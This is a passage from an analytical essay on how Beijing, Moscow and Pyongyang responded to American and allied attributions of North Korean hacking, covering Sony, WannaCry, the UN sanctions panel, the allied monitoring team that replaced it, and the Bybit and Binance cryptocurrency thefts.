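| File-destroying routine | Bangladesh Bank, other Asian banks and, indirectly, Sony | Anyone with the malware samples |
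| Attempts to download the false CV | The hackers' accounts and Bangladesh Bank | The bank and its investigators |
| Nearly matching passwords | Bangladesh Bank and another hack | The FBI and the foreign agency |
| Shared devices and recovery addresses | The accounts used against Sony and the bank | The FBI and the companies that ran the accounts |
| Logins from North Korean addresses | The accounts and Pyongyang | The FBI and those companies |
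| Park's work in Dalian | Park and Chosun Expo | The FBI, and China from its own records |

Outsiders can check the code more easily than the rest of the evidence, and BAE Systems had already published its analysis of the WannaCry table in May 2017. Because hackers can share or sell code, Shields relies on the number of matches rather than any single match.

Outsiders can check almost none of the evidence from shared devices and logins. Shields prints many of the hackers' email addresses, but he replaces the eight most important North Korean IP addresses with numbered labels. He also counts a login as North Korean if it began in North Korea and passed through a commercial relay, which readers cannot confirm without the relay's records. When the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed the charges, it gave security companies details of the hackers' accounts, so they as well as the FBI could investigate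 further.

A hostile government could still claim that the FBI had invented the records. More documents from the FBI would not answer that objection, but access to the original logs or testimony from the companies that kept them might. China could also check part of the case without trusting Washington, by looking for Park's team in Dalian and asking who had been using the Chinese address that Sony's computers contacted.

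### What Pyongyang and Beijing said

North Korea answered on 14 September 2018, when Han Yong Song, a foreign ministry official, said that Park "is a non-existent entity" and that the crimes had "nothing to do with us", according to The Washington Times (2018). The denial was unusually specific, and Beijing was well placed to assess it, because if Park had worked in Dalian, Chinese officials had presumably let him into the country.

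English-language searches found neither a Chinese reply to the complaint nor transcripts of the foreign ministry's briefings from those days, so a spokesman may have answered a question about it that foreign reporters did not cover. No Russian reply to the complaint has yet been found, nor has a reply from either government to the 2021 indictment, but these gaps should not be taken as evidence that the governments stayed silent.

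Diplomacy may help explain why Beijing said little or nothing in 2018. Three days after the charges became public, China's top legislator, Li Zhanshu, attended a parade in Pyongyang as President Xi's envoy. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that he praised North Korea's efforts for peace and hoped both sides would carry out the agreement Trump and Kim had reached in Singapore. *U.S. Presses Criminal Charges and Sanctions against North Korean Cyber Operative* (2018), from the Washington think tank FDD, noted that the nuclear talks were already struggling. A public argument about hacking would not have helped them. This explanation fits March 2017 less well, because relations between Beijing and Pyongyang were colder then and China had just suspended imports of North Korean coal, yet no Chinese comment on the planned charges has turned up.

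A simpler explanation is that Beijing speaks up when someone accuses Chinese citizens or companies. Lu's answer to Recto fits this, as does a foreign ministry statement in September 2016, after American prosecutors charged a Chinese company with helping to finance North Korea's nuclear programme. The ministry objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against Chinese companies and people, according to DW's *China opposes US sanctions against firm tied to North Korea* (2016). When the United States charged two Chinese nationals with hacking in December 2018, Hua Chunying accused it of "fabricating facts out of thin air", according to Zhou's *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says* (2018). The complaint against Park, three months earlier, charged no Chinese citizen. March 2017 is again harder to explain because newspapers did mention Chinese middlemen,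 although a ministry can more easily ignore a leak about possible charges than the charges themselves.

Embarrassment may also explain why China said little, since Shields writes that members of the conspiracy had worked there. But in 2014 the prospect of embarrassment led China to respond quickly, with Hua rejecting talk of a Chinese role in the Sony hack.

There is no sign that the fuller case changed Beijing's position on Sony. Hua had said China would judge on the facts, and the complaint contained hundreds of them, including some that Chinese police could have investigated without American help. Beijing is not known to have reached a conclusion from them or explained why they were insufficient. This suggests, though not strongly, that disclosure alone was not enough, because the details came almost four years after the hack, when China had little left to decide, and anything it told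 Washington or Pyongyang in private would have left no public trace.

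## WannaCry, 2017: attention turns to the American origin of the tool

China and Russia are not known to have said much about the Bangladesh Bank theft, but Vladimir Putin commented on WannaCry within three days. He was talking about who had made one part of the program, while the later dispute was about who had released it.

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. It spread using EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for Microsoft Windows. Researchers said the NSA had built EternalBlue, according to a Reuters report in the Daily Mirror (2017). The exploit was stolen, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. WannaCry's creators then combined it with a program that locked files and demanded $300 to $600 in bitcoin. WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. Microsoft had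 released a fix in March, but many Windows owners had not installed it.

The question "who was behind WannaCry?" could mean who made the tool that let the worm spread, or who built the rest of the worm and released it. Few people doubted that the NSA had made the tool.

### Putin's answer in Beijing

Putin was in Beijing on 15 May for the Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas investment programme. A reporter asked him about the attack and continued allegations of Russian involvement. According to the Kremlin's *[Putin] Replies to journalists’ questions* (2017), he answered that Microsoft had already "named the culprits" and blamed American security agencies. He denied the allegations.

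Nobody in the exchange mentioned North Korea, and the United States did not formally accuse it until seven months later. Putin was deflecting blame from Russia. His remark cannot count as a Russian reply to the attribution, though it is easy to quote as one.

The translation of Putin's remark also matters. Agence France-Presse, in Arab News, has him saying that Microsoft's leaders had called American special services "the source of the virus", while DW's *Putin* (2017) gives the phrase as "initial source". Calling the services a source may mean only that the virus came from them, whereas calling them a culprit implies guilt. Even "source of the virus" overstates their role if it refers to the whole worm, because the Shadow Brokers had leaked the means of spreading it and somebody else had to supply the rest.

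Microsoft had not accused the NSA of releasing anything. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the attack showed why governments should not stockpile software flaws. In a passage that Just Security's *Three Questions on the WannaCry Attribution to North Korea* quotes, he compared the leak to thieves taking Tomahawk missiles from the American military. In that comparison the military is careless, but it does not fire the missiles. (Germany's interior ministry thought Smith was shifting the blame himself. DW quotes its spokesman as saying that a company which had not done its homework was mixing up cause and effect.)

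Putin also called for high-level political talks on protection against such attacks, warning that "genies" from secret laboratories could turn on their creators. He said that Russia had offered the United States a cyber security agreement the year before, and that Washington had refused, then said it was ready to reconsider, then done nothing. His proposal was unlikely to get far, because Washington had recently accused Moscow of hacking to influence the 2016 presidential election, but it had substance, since the risk he described had just come true.

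### The Chinese press takes up the theme

Chinese state media took a similar line. On 16 May the state broadcaster CGTN relayed Putin's charge in *Russia blames US for ransomware outbreak* (Chen, 2017). The text was more careful than the blunt headline, and said Putin insisted that Americans had invented the tools the criminals used.

An editorial in the state-run China Daily then claimed that "so far no clues have been uncovered" about who was behind the worm. It focused on the leaked NSA code, accused the United States of hypocrisy over cyber espionage and over its restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, and concluded that China should hurry to develop its own core technologies. The China Project's *China points finger at America, not North Korea, for cyber attacks* (2017) presents the newspaper's opinion as China's. The editorial was not a government statement, although a state-run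 paper shows which arguments Beijing is content to see in print.

The claim that there were "no clues" was also wrong, or soon would be, though it would have been fair to say there was no proof. Private companies pointed to North Korea within days of the outbreak, and Western newspapers were already calling it the top suspect.

The China Project also cites a New York Times explanation for China's reluctance to suspect North Korea. A finding against North Korea, whose internet traffic ran mainly through China, would have embarrassed Beijing. The timing was also bad, because on 14 May North Korea had launched a missile hours before its own delegation was due at the Belt and Road Forum. The worm had hit tens of thousands of institutions in China and many in Russia, so both governments could study infected computers in their own countries, but neither is known to have published a finding about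 who released the worm.

### The accusation of December 2017

The Washington Post had already reported in June that the NSA blamed North Korea, and Britain had blamed it publicly in October. Bossert made the accusation formal on the evening of 18 December, writing in the Wall Street Journal that "North Korea is directly responsible", as Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) reported.

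At his briefing the next morning, according to the White House transcript, Bossert said the government had relied on technical links to tools, methods and infrastructure that it already attributed to North Korea. He added that there was "some of it I can't share, unfortunately". He admitted that a smoking gun is hard to find. Analysts had instead combined the code with habits they recognised from earlier attacks. He gave less evidence than the FBI had offered on Sony, with no addresses, samples or logs.

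Kristen Eichensehr, the law professor who wrote the Just Security article, called the WannaCry attribution the least-supported American attribution to date. She thought it especially unlikely to satisfy the states that had pushed a UN expert group to say in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated". She later argued in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that legal standards should govern any such accusation a government makes publicly.

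Other American lawyers were puzzled about what the announcement was for. Goldsmith (2017), in *The Strange WannaCry Attribution*, pointed out that Bossert promised accountability but announced no penalty, and that Bossert conceded Washington had few left to impose. Adams and Reiss (2017), in *How Should International Law Treat Cyberattacks like WannaCry?*, noticed that he spoke of "bad behavior" without saying what law North Korea had broken. Bossert also asked other governments for nothing very specific. This vagueness makes the evidence harder to judge, because how much proof is enough depends on what the proof is for.

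### What the allies said they knew

The five allies that had seen the American analysis (Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan) did not all make the same claim.

The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that "North Korean actors known as the Lazarus Group" were responsible. This names the hackers and their country but does not quite say that the government ordered the attack. In DW's *US and UK blame North Korea for WannaCry cyberattack*, an American official was surer and went further, expressing a "very high level of confidence" that the group had acted on the North Korean government's behalf.

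Australia said it could "confirm" that North Korea carried out the attack. The Australian Government's *Attributing the ‘WannaCry’ ramsomware to North Korea* (2017) cites advice from Australian intelligence agencies and consultations with allies. By contrast, in *The U.S. Statement on North Korea’s Cyberattacks* (2017), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a spokesman mentioned no analysis and said that Japan "supports the announcement" from the perspective of "maximizing pressure on North Korea".

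Agreement among five governments that have read the same American analysis is not equivalent to five independent findings. Australia's agencies may have added something of their own, but Australia's government did not specify what. Japan gave pressure on Pyongyang as a reason for endorsing the attribution, which made it easier to call the attribution political.

The allies did not agree on the motive. Bossert thought the attackers wanted havoc and that money was "an ancillary side benefit", because victims who paid did not get their files back. The British statement said the attack showed North Korean actors using hacking to get around sanctions, which suggests that money was the goal. In June, Vesselin Bontchev had offered a third explanation in a comment on Schneier on Security's *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea* (2017). He accepted that the worm's author had access to the Lazarus Group's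 source code, but he suspected a private operation that had gone wrong or escaped too early, because the program had serious bugs and its ransom note was in awful Korean.

That possibility affects whether the attack can be attributed to the North Korean state as well as to the hackers. The blog Errata Security (2018) accepted that groups tied to North Korea were responsible, but questioned whether they had acted on orders and whether Pyongyang had meant to disable British hospitals. Bossert said he was comfortable that the North Korean government had directed the attack through intermediaries. He may have had intelligence that showed this, but nothing he made public did. Errata Security argued that he should release the evidence so that people could challenge it.

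### What China and Russia were shown

Neither China nor Russia was on Bossert's list, and there is no public sign that Washington privately briefed either on WannaCry. After the Sony hack, by contrast, the State Department claimed to have shared information with Beijing.

Yet Bossert said that people in Russia and China had taken the attack badly, and he called on "other countries in the region" to act against North Koreans who travel abroad to hack or who rely on outsiders with better internet access. China must have been high among the countries he meant, and if it had seen only the article and the briefing, he was asking it to act on his word.

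emptywheel's *The Bankrupt Attribution of WannaCry* observed that he also drew on the work of security companies without naming one of them, Kaspersky. Moscow would have found Kaspersky harder to dismiss as a source. At the same briefing, he listed the removal of Kaspersky's software from American government networks among the administration's successes.

President Trump had also given sceptics an argument that Moscow could have used to reject the WannaCry finding. When casting doubt on Russian interference in the 2016 election, he had said it was very hard to know who was behind a hack unless you caught the hackers in the act. A reporter reminded Bossert of this remark. "Very true," Bossert replied, before saying that in this case the government now had the evidence. The New York Times, in a report carried by The Phnom Penh Post, noted that the same intelligence agencies, and some of the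 same experts, had built the cases against both Russia and North Korea.

### No reply found from Beijing or Moscow

Searches in English, Chinese and Russian found no official Chinese or Russian reply to the attribution from 19 to 22 December. They also did not find full transcripts of the briefings held on those days by the Kremlin and the two foreign ministries, so a spokesman may have answered a question that no news agency reported.

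The Chinese foreign ministry was focused on other subjects. It devoted nearly its whole briefing on 19 December to the new American national security strategy, according to The Diplomat (2017). Hua Chunying said it was futile for any country or report to "distort the facts or hurl malicious slander". She was talking about the strategy, although the date could make her remark look like an answer about WannaCry. Bossert's article had appeared that morning, Beijing time, and his briefing began only at about ten that night. The Swiss Embassy in Beijing's *The Weekly Press Review* (2017) reports that Hua discussed border talks with India and a meeting with Afghan and Pakistani ministers at her briefings on 20 and 21 December.

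North Korea answered on 21 December, when a foreign ministry spokesman said that Pyongyang had "nothing to do with cyberattack" and saw no need to respond case by case to "such absurd allegations", according to The Washington Times (2017). He also called the accusation a "grave political provocation" with "ulterior motives", according to DW's *North Korea denies US cyberattack accusation* (2017).

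Four days later Pak Song Il, a North Korean diplomat at the United Nations, told the Associated Press, "If they are so sure, show us the evidence" (The Washington Times, 2017). His reported remarks did not offer a joint investigation, as Pyongyang had over Sony. But his demand was reasonable, and American critics of the announcement were making it too.

Washington partly met that demand nine months later, when the complaint against Park Jin Hyok set out the technical links between WannaCry and earlier hacks. Pyongyang then denied that Park existed. emptywheel's *In media res*, an independent reading of the complaint, found that it made the case for North Korea's role in the May outbreak less convincing, because it tied the first version of the worm to older hacks and then had to argue that the same people had made the later versions.

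### What the tool's origin proves

The American origin of EternalBlue is almost useless as evidence of who released WannaCry. If the worm had appeared while only the NSA held the exploit, that would have been strong evidence against the NSA or whoever had stolen the exploit from it. But the Shadow Brokers had already published the code, so a North Korean unit, a criminal gang or a student could have downloaded it. Its American origin therefore does nothing to clear North Korea.

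Investigators therefore had to look at the parts the attackers had added. Bossert said that the attackers had "cobbled together" a tool that they "didn't entirely create themselves", and that the way they joined the pieces revealed who they were.

The tool's origin does matter in dividing blame for the damage. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, imagined a Somali terrorist bombing New York with explosives from the Syrian government. He wrote that nobody would discuss that attack without discussing Syria. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Syria hands over the explosives in his example, whereas the NSA's tool was stolen. Explosives stolen from a badly guarded army depot would be a closer comparison. Either way, someone would still have to find the bomber, and Williams never suggested otherwise.

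Putin had blamed the maker of the tool for the attack. When Bossert was asked how much the NSA was to blame, he answered "not at all", though he allowed that the government needed to protect its tools better. The North Koreans, he said, "took a vulnerability, modified it into a weapon, and deployed it recklessly". That account comes close to making them the weapon's only makers, but what leaked from the NSA was already a working exploit for the vulnerability.

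His better argument was the government's procedure for handling software flaws. He said the government tells software companies about almost 90 percent of the flaws it finds and keeps the rest for national security. Moscow, Beijing or Microsoft could fairly ask whether that share is right, but the answer would not show who was behind WannaCry.

A more careful critic could have used the tool's origin to question the NSA's reliability as a source. The NSA had lost the exploit and had reportedly concluded by June that North Korea was to blame. It had an interest in moving attention from the tool to whoever used it. Its conclusion could still be correct, but this is a good reason to want confirmation from somebody with different interests. The same problem would arise if a careless company had an AI model stolen and then named the thief.

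Microsoft could supply some of that confirmation. It had its own reputation to protect, because the flaw was in its software, but it had no reason to shield the NSA, which it had publicly criticised in May. In December Bossert's *It's Official* cited Microsoft's finding that "cyber affiliates of the North Korean government" had carried out the attack, and Smith publicly blamed North Korea too. Putin, who had earlier cited Microsoft as his authority on the culprits, is not known to have commented on the company's attribution to North Korea.

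## The UN panel that included Chinese and Russian experts, and its replacement

The UN Panel of Experts, which included a Chinese and a Russian expert, monitored sanctions on North Korea from 2009 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. Neither the Chinese nor the Russian government is known to have answered the American accusation that North Korea was behind WannaCry, but a 2019 panel report treated the worm as North Korea's work. The panel's reports are probably the closest that people from rival powers have come to describing North Korean hacking in a shared text.

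### How the Panel worked

The Security Council set up the Panel after North Korea's second nuclear test. In later years it had eight experts, by custom one from each of the Council's five permanent members, one each from Japan and South Korea, and one from another part of the world. The UN Secretary-General appointed them for their knowledge of subjects such as missiles, shipping or finance. They served in a personal capacity, so a finding that the Russian expert accepted did not bind Russia. But governments nominated their own people and sometimes interfered with their work. In September 2018 the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressing the Panel to rewrite a report that described Russian breaches of the sanctions.

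The Panel could investigate and make recommendations but could not punish anyone. It sent each report to the Council's sanctions committee, which includes all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus. Chinese and Russian diplomats therefore saw the findings before the public did.

The Panel's written guidance came from a Council working group, which in 2006 recommended methods for all sanctions panels. It said experts should rely on documents and their own observations where they could, seek independent sources that confirmed each other, and give those they accused a chance to reply. The guidance deals more with how to collect evidence than with how sure experts need to be. Because the Panel could not force anyone to hand over records, it could hardly have promised to meet a court's standard of proof.

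The Panel could write to governments, though, and some answered in detail. Italy told the Panel that a North Korean intelligence agent was collecting €850 a month in rent on a flat in Rome and had €4,071.16 in an Italian bank. When investigating hacks, the Panel asked the countries concerned for the results of their own investigations, including technical details and any view on who was responsible.

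### What the Panel found about hacking

The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) contains the Panel's report for February to August of that year. The Panel was investigating at least 35 reported cases in which North Koreans had attacked banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, or had used malware to generate coins. It named 17 of the countries affected, including South Korea, which had ten cases, but not China or Russia.

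In one case, hackers broke into the systems that run a country's cash machines and made them pay out 10,000 times in five hours, to accomplices in more than 20 countries. In Chile, they approached an employee of Redbanc, a network that connects banks, with a job offer and interviewed the employee in Spanish over Skype before asking them to download malware. The hackers reportedly attacked the South Korean exchange Bithumb at least four times, taking about $65 million in all.

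Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the Panel's former finance expert, picked out the hacking as one of the report's most noteworthy findings in an interview with 38 North (2019), an American website about North Korea. In the summary, the Panel wrote that North Korean hackers raise money for weapons of mass destruction, "with total proceeds to date estimated at up to $2 billion". The summary makes the Panel seem surer than it was. In the body of the report, the Panel attributed the figure to "some estimates", without naming an estimator or a method, and the link to weapons to a single unnamed government.

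The Panel credited its other findings on hacking to a mixture of sources:

| Finding in the 2019 report | Where the Panel got it |
|---|---|
| Hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau | The Panel's own earlier report, and a member state |
| Hackers laundered the WannaCry ransoms through several currencies | A member state's investigation, with press reports |
| 10,000 cash-machine payouts in five hours | The security company Symantec |
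| Malware sent newly generated coins to a university in Pyongyang | The security company AlienVault |
| Who really ran a company called Marine Chain | The Panel's own interviews and documents |
| Marine Chain's ties to North Korean hackers | A member state |

Marine Chain, a Hong Kong company, offered investors digital tokens that represented shares in ships. Its official chief executive was Jonathan Foong, a Singapore shipping veteran. The Panel obtained his contract, company papers and his own account, and concluded that he took orders from the sole investor, Julien Kim, who called himself Tony Walker. Kim sent money through Hong Kong front companies, using a different one each time. A Chinese or Russian expert could have gone through the same papers, but the papers did not connect the company to hacking. The Panel based that connection on a government's statement that at least one employee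 had links to North Korean hackers.

The Panel rarely named the governments that supplied its information about hacking. When it cited "a Member State" and then "another Member State", readers could not tell whether two intelligence services had reached the same view separately or had read each other's reports. It is also unclear whether the allies who endorsed the American finding on WannaCry had reached it independently. The Panel discussed the WannaCry ransoms among other North Korean cases, but did not argue that North Korea was responsible for the worm.

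Later reports were similarly cautious. In 2021 the Panel cited a member state's estimate that North Korea had stolen about $316 million in virtual assets between 2019 and November 2020. For 2022 it reported two estimates, South Korea's of $630 million and a security company's of more than $1 billion. In March 2024 it wrote that it was investigating 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. It had not concluded that North Korea carried out all 58. The total also can't be compared with the 35 cases from 2019 to measure how much hacking had grown, because the earlier count included banks.

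### Where the experts objected

An expert who disagreed with a finding could have a footnote added. In 2019 "some experts", whom the report does not name, used one to argue that the projectiles North Korea launched on 4 and 9 May were "tactical guided weapons" and not short-range ballistic missiles. The distinction mattered because the Council's resolutions ban ballistic missile launches. The paragraphs on hacking have no such footnote.

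That silence means more than a foreign ministry's silence, because the Panel's experts were responsible for the text and had an obvious way to object, and some of them did so elsewhere in the same report. At the least, the Chinese and Russian experts did not think the hacking findings were worth disputing on the record.

The Chinese and Russian experts may still have doubted the findings, since an expert can agree that a government told the Panel something without agreeing that it is true. Accepting the findings also had few consequences, because the five recommendations that follow them are mostly about better security and regulation, and none proposes sanctions on a named hacker.

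More was at stake in a dispute over oil. The Council had capped North Korea's imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. In June 2019 the United States, with 25 other countries, told the sanctions committee that North Korea had already broken the cap and that all further deliveries must stop. It supplied satellite images and calculations for 70 tanker deliveries. By its estimate, even if each tanker had been only a third full, these deliveries and the oil that China and Russia themselves had reported sending would together have exceeded the cap.

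China replied that it needed "more evidence and information to make a judgment on this issue", very close to what Hua Chunying had said about Sony in 2014. Russia called a decision premature and said it was still considering the American information and modelling. The American case depended on guesses about how full the tankers were, so there was some reason to ask for more evidence. But satellite images of tankers are easier to examine than secret intelligence about hackers, and agreeing would have obliged China and Russia to stop their own sales.

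The oil and missile disputes both concerned findings with consequences under the Council's resolutions, while the hacking findings required much less of anyone and drew no recorded objection. Two disputes are limited evidence, but they suggest that the Panel gave rival powers a common procedure and a text they could tolerate, without settling how much proof would oblige any of them to act.

### Russia ends the Panel

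The Council postponed a vote planned for 22 March 2024 on renewing the Panel for another year, to allow more negotiation. On 28 March, Russia vetoed the renewal. China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour, according to Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said the Panel had been "reduced to playing into the hands of Western approaches", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. *Navigating controversies*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, adds that Russia accused the experts of reprinting biased information and analysing "newspaper headlines and poor-quality photos". Russia thus rejected the Panel's evidence and called its work politicised, and by voting to close the Panel it also rejected the forum.

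The complaint about sources had some merit. The Panel's 2019 section on hacking cites Forbes and Bloomberg articles along with information from governments. On arms shipments, a subject much closer to Moscow's interests, the Observer Research Foundation concedes that the Panel published no direct, hard evidence that cargo shipped from North Korea to Russia consisted of weapons.

But if Russia had mainly wanted better sources, then instead of using its veto it could have pressed for stricter rules and kept an expert on the Panel to enforce them. Russia and China had both voted to renew the Panel in 2022 and 2023, the International Crisis Group notes, although Russia tried to narrow its work in 2023. By spring 2024, the experts were looking into Russia's own dealings with North Korea. The Crisis Group also notes that Moscow had become more willing to protect friendly governments in the Council.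 In August 2023, Russia vetoed sanctions on Mali, where another UN panel had reported on Russian paramilitaries.

On 29 March Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, gave TASS a broader reason. She said the Council could no longer handle Korea "according to the old patterns" and that years of sanctions had not made the region safer. She was objecting to the sanctions themselves, so better evidence of breaches could not answer her objection. China took a similar view and had supported a Russian proposal to give the sanctions an expiry date, but it did not vote against the Panel.

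None of these remarks concerned hacking. The UN lost its regular reports on North Korean thefts because of a dispute over arms and sanctions policy. The sanctions and the committee that oversees them remained in place.

### Eleven allies take over

In October 2024 eleven governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do similar work outside the UN. They are the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada), South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Six of the eleven had blamed North Korea for WannaCry in 2017.

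In its first report, published in May 2025, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) said its purpose was to continue the Panel's work. The member governments were more careful in a letter that the UN Security Council (2025) circulated, writing that the team "does not replace the Panel". Both descriptions are fair, since the MSMT took on the Panel's subject but not its UN mandate. The first report dealt mainly with military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

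The second, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), appeared on 22 October and covers only hacking and the North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false identities. (DPRK is short for North Korea's official name.) It reports that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, with most of the 2025 amount coming from the exchange Bybit. *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that American officials said in January that North Korea had since stolen another $400 million, which took the 2025 total above $2 billion.

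The MSMT's totals are minimums, whereas the Panel's 2019 estimate of "up to $2 billion" was an upper limit on everything North Korea might have stolen until then. According to a note, the 2024 figure includes only thefts the member governments could attribute to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty", and the true amount may be higher. This way of counting is more useful, although the note does not define the threshold or identify who applied it.

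The team's greatest advantage is detail. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) credits it with bringing together information scattered across company research, independent investigations and the Panel's reports, and with giving a more concrete sense of the scale of North Korea's remote work. The team's report divides the loose label Lazarus Group into four groups under the 110 Research Institute, apparently the unit that American prosecutors called Lab 110. The four include TraderTraitor, which specializes in stealing cryptocurrency, and Temp.Hermit, which the report blames for the Sony, Bangladesh Bank and WannaCry attacks. For the claim about those attacks, however, the report cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, not new evidence from any of the eleven governments.

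The report also names Chinese traders who allegedly turned stolen coins into cash, and its annexes list cryptocurrency addresses that outsiders can check. It describes 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers in China and money laundering through at least fifteen Chinese banks. One case study covers an animation studio in Dalian, the city where Park Jin Hyok had worked.

According to the MSMT, some of its members had given China most of the information about China in 2024, including the identities of North Korean and Chinese people involved. If so, Beijing could have checked the names against its own bank and immigration records. The report's executive summary mentions no Chinese reply to that information. Even with the names, China could still reasonably have asked what evidence had led the eleven governments to them.

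Russia could also test some of the claims. The report describes Konni, a North Korean hacking group that since at least 2012 has spied mainly on Russian officials and others connected with Russian foreign policy. If that is right, Russian security services may have evidence about North Korean hackers that no Western government has, and a reason to want them stopped.

The new arrangement may not be much faster. The Panel's 2019 report covered events up to 2 August and came out in early September, even though it had to pass through a committee that included China and Russia. The MSMT's report covered events up to September 2025 and came out on 22 October, nearly eighteen months after the Panel closed. The team does have more freedom over when to report, it can give a whole volume to one subject, and no outside government can delay its publications. That freedom will matter most when a finding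 embarrasses China or Russia.

### Who checks the checkers

The MSMT says it checked its report's content against multiple sources, "lending high confidence to the assertions herein", but some of the report's claims are less certain. It lists two hacking groups under the heading "Unconfirmed Affiliation", and only one unnamed government assesses that Kim Jong Un "probably" has a direct line to the hackers. The team deserves credit for including these qualifications, but they mean that its general statement of high confidence does not apply to every claim.

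The British and American versions of the governments' joint statement differ on the central finding. The UK government's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* says that North Korean bodies under UN sanctions carry out "many" of the activities described, while the American text, from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2025), says "the majority". The difference matters legally because UN members must freeze the assets of the bodies on the sanctions list, though it may be only a drafting slip. The report itself goes further, stating that nearly all of the hacking and related work takes place under the direction of sanctioned bodies and for their benefit. This need not contradict either version of the statement, since directing an operation is different from carrying it out. If the eleven governments disagreed, they published no record of it comparable to the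 Panel's footnotes.

Much of the evidence still comes from the same kinds of sources. The Panel cited unnamed member states and security companies, and so does the MSMT, whose footnotes repeatedly read "MSMT Participating State information". But Chinese and Russian experts can no longer question that evidence before publication. A Russian expert on the Panel who suspected that someone had planted clues, as the forger of Olympic Destroyer did, could have said so while the Panel was still writing. His colleagues would have had to answer him, whether he was right or just being obstructive. The MSMT's eleven allies can check one another's work, and some may do it well, but they have much less reason to look for a mistake whose discovery would help North Korea.

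The MSMT also cites the former UN Panel's March 2023 report as a source on the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which runs most of the hacking units. A critic in Moscow who dismisses the MSMT as a Western club would still have to explain why a panel with a Russian member published similar findings. This reply to critics will weaken as units reorganise and the Panel's findings go out of date.

The team did invite questions. Jonathan Fritz, a State Department official, briefed UN members on the report in January 2026, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. UN Web TV's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) 2nd Report Rollout Event* describes a session of about 75 minutes, to which the eleven governments invited all UN member states. Diplomats could question the team and specialists from companies including Mandiant, Palo Alto Networks and the French firm Sekoia.io. So a Chinese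 or Russian diplomat could have challenged the people who traced the thefts, but only after publication, and could not have changed the text or added a note to it.

North Korea had rejected the exercise before it took place. Its mission to the UN called the team illegal and "recklessly formed" outside the UN system, and described the hacking allegations as "a fabricated story based on imagination", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Its objection to the forum is easier to defend than its denial of the hacking, because the Security Council did not create the MSMT and no UN member has agreed to accept its findings. A Lowy Institute analysis, summarised in WorldECR's *New North Korea sanctions monitoring team faces ‘legitimacy’ challenges* (2025), had warned of this weakness the previous March. The weakness gives any government that dislikes the findings a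 reason not to discuss them, though it does not make them false.

The eleven governments seem to recognise the problem. In their joint statement, they urged the Security Council to bring back the Panel "in the same strength and structure", which would again put a Chinese and a Russian expert on it. The Council could do so only if Russia did not veto it.

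## Bybit, 2025, and Binance, 2026: record thefts and a reply of "not aware"

Most of the money in the MSMT's total for 2025 came from one theft. On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Fortune (2025) put the theft at roughly 40 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen that year. It was the largest on record until October 2026, when hackers took about four times as much from Binance, the world's biggest exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea for both thefts. Analysts in Beijing and Moscow could trace the stolen money from the first hour, whereas they had no access to most of the evidence about Sony or WannaCry.

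On 26 February, the FBI accused North Korea of the Bybit theft, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025). The FBI's short notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, lists 51 Ethereum addresses and asks cryptocurrency companies to block payments from them. It contains no malware, no login records and no account of how the hackers got in.

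The FBI defines TraderTraitor as North Korean activity, so using the name repeats the accusation and adds only the claim that the same people had robbed others before. The FBI did not explain how it had recognised them.

The FBI wrote that the 51 addresses "are holding or have held assets from the theft", which anyone can check. It also described them as "operated by or closely connected to North Korean TraderTraitor actors", which nobody can confirm from public payment records alone. "Closely connected to" could include a launderer in another country who handled the coins for a fee.

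### How to follow stolen coins

Anyone can read a cryptocurrency's public ledger, or blockchain, while only the banks and the authorities can see records of transfers between banks, such as those the thieves made after the Bangladesh Bank theft. Thousands of computers around the world keep copies of the blockchain, and free websites let people search it for the time and amount of a payment and the addresses that sent and received it. An address works like an account number with no name attached, and whoever knows its private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins there.

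An analyst in Moscow could check what the FBI wrote about Bybit without asking the FBI for help. She would look up the address from which Bybit lost its coins and note which addresses received payments from it on 21 February. She would then trace the coins onward from those addresses until they stopped moving or the trail became unclear. She could also start from an address on the FBI's list and work backwards to see whether its coins came from Bybit.

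Thieves try to make the work harder, and some of their methods hide more than others:

| What the thieves do | What the public ledger records | What the analyst still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Send coins to a new address | Both addresses, the amount and the time | Whether the thieves control the new address |
| Mix stolen coins with other coins | Every payment in and out | Which of the coins paid out count as stolen |
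| Swap one coin for another through an automated program | Usually both halves of the swap | Little, if the program is public |
| Move value to another blockchain | A payment in on one ledger and a payment out on another | That the two payments belong together |
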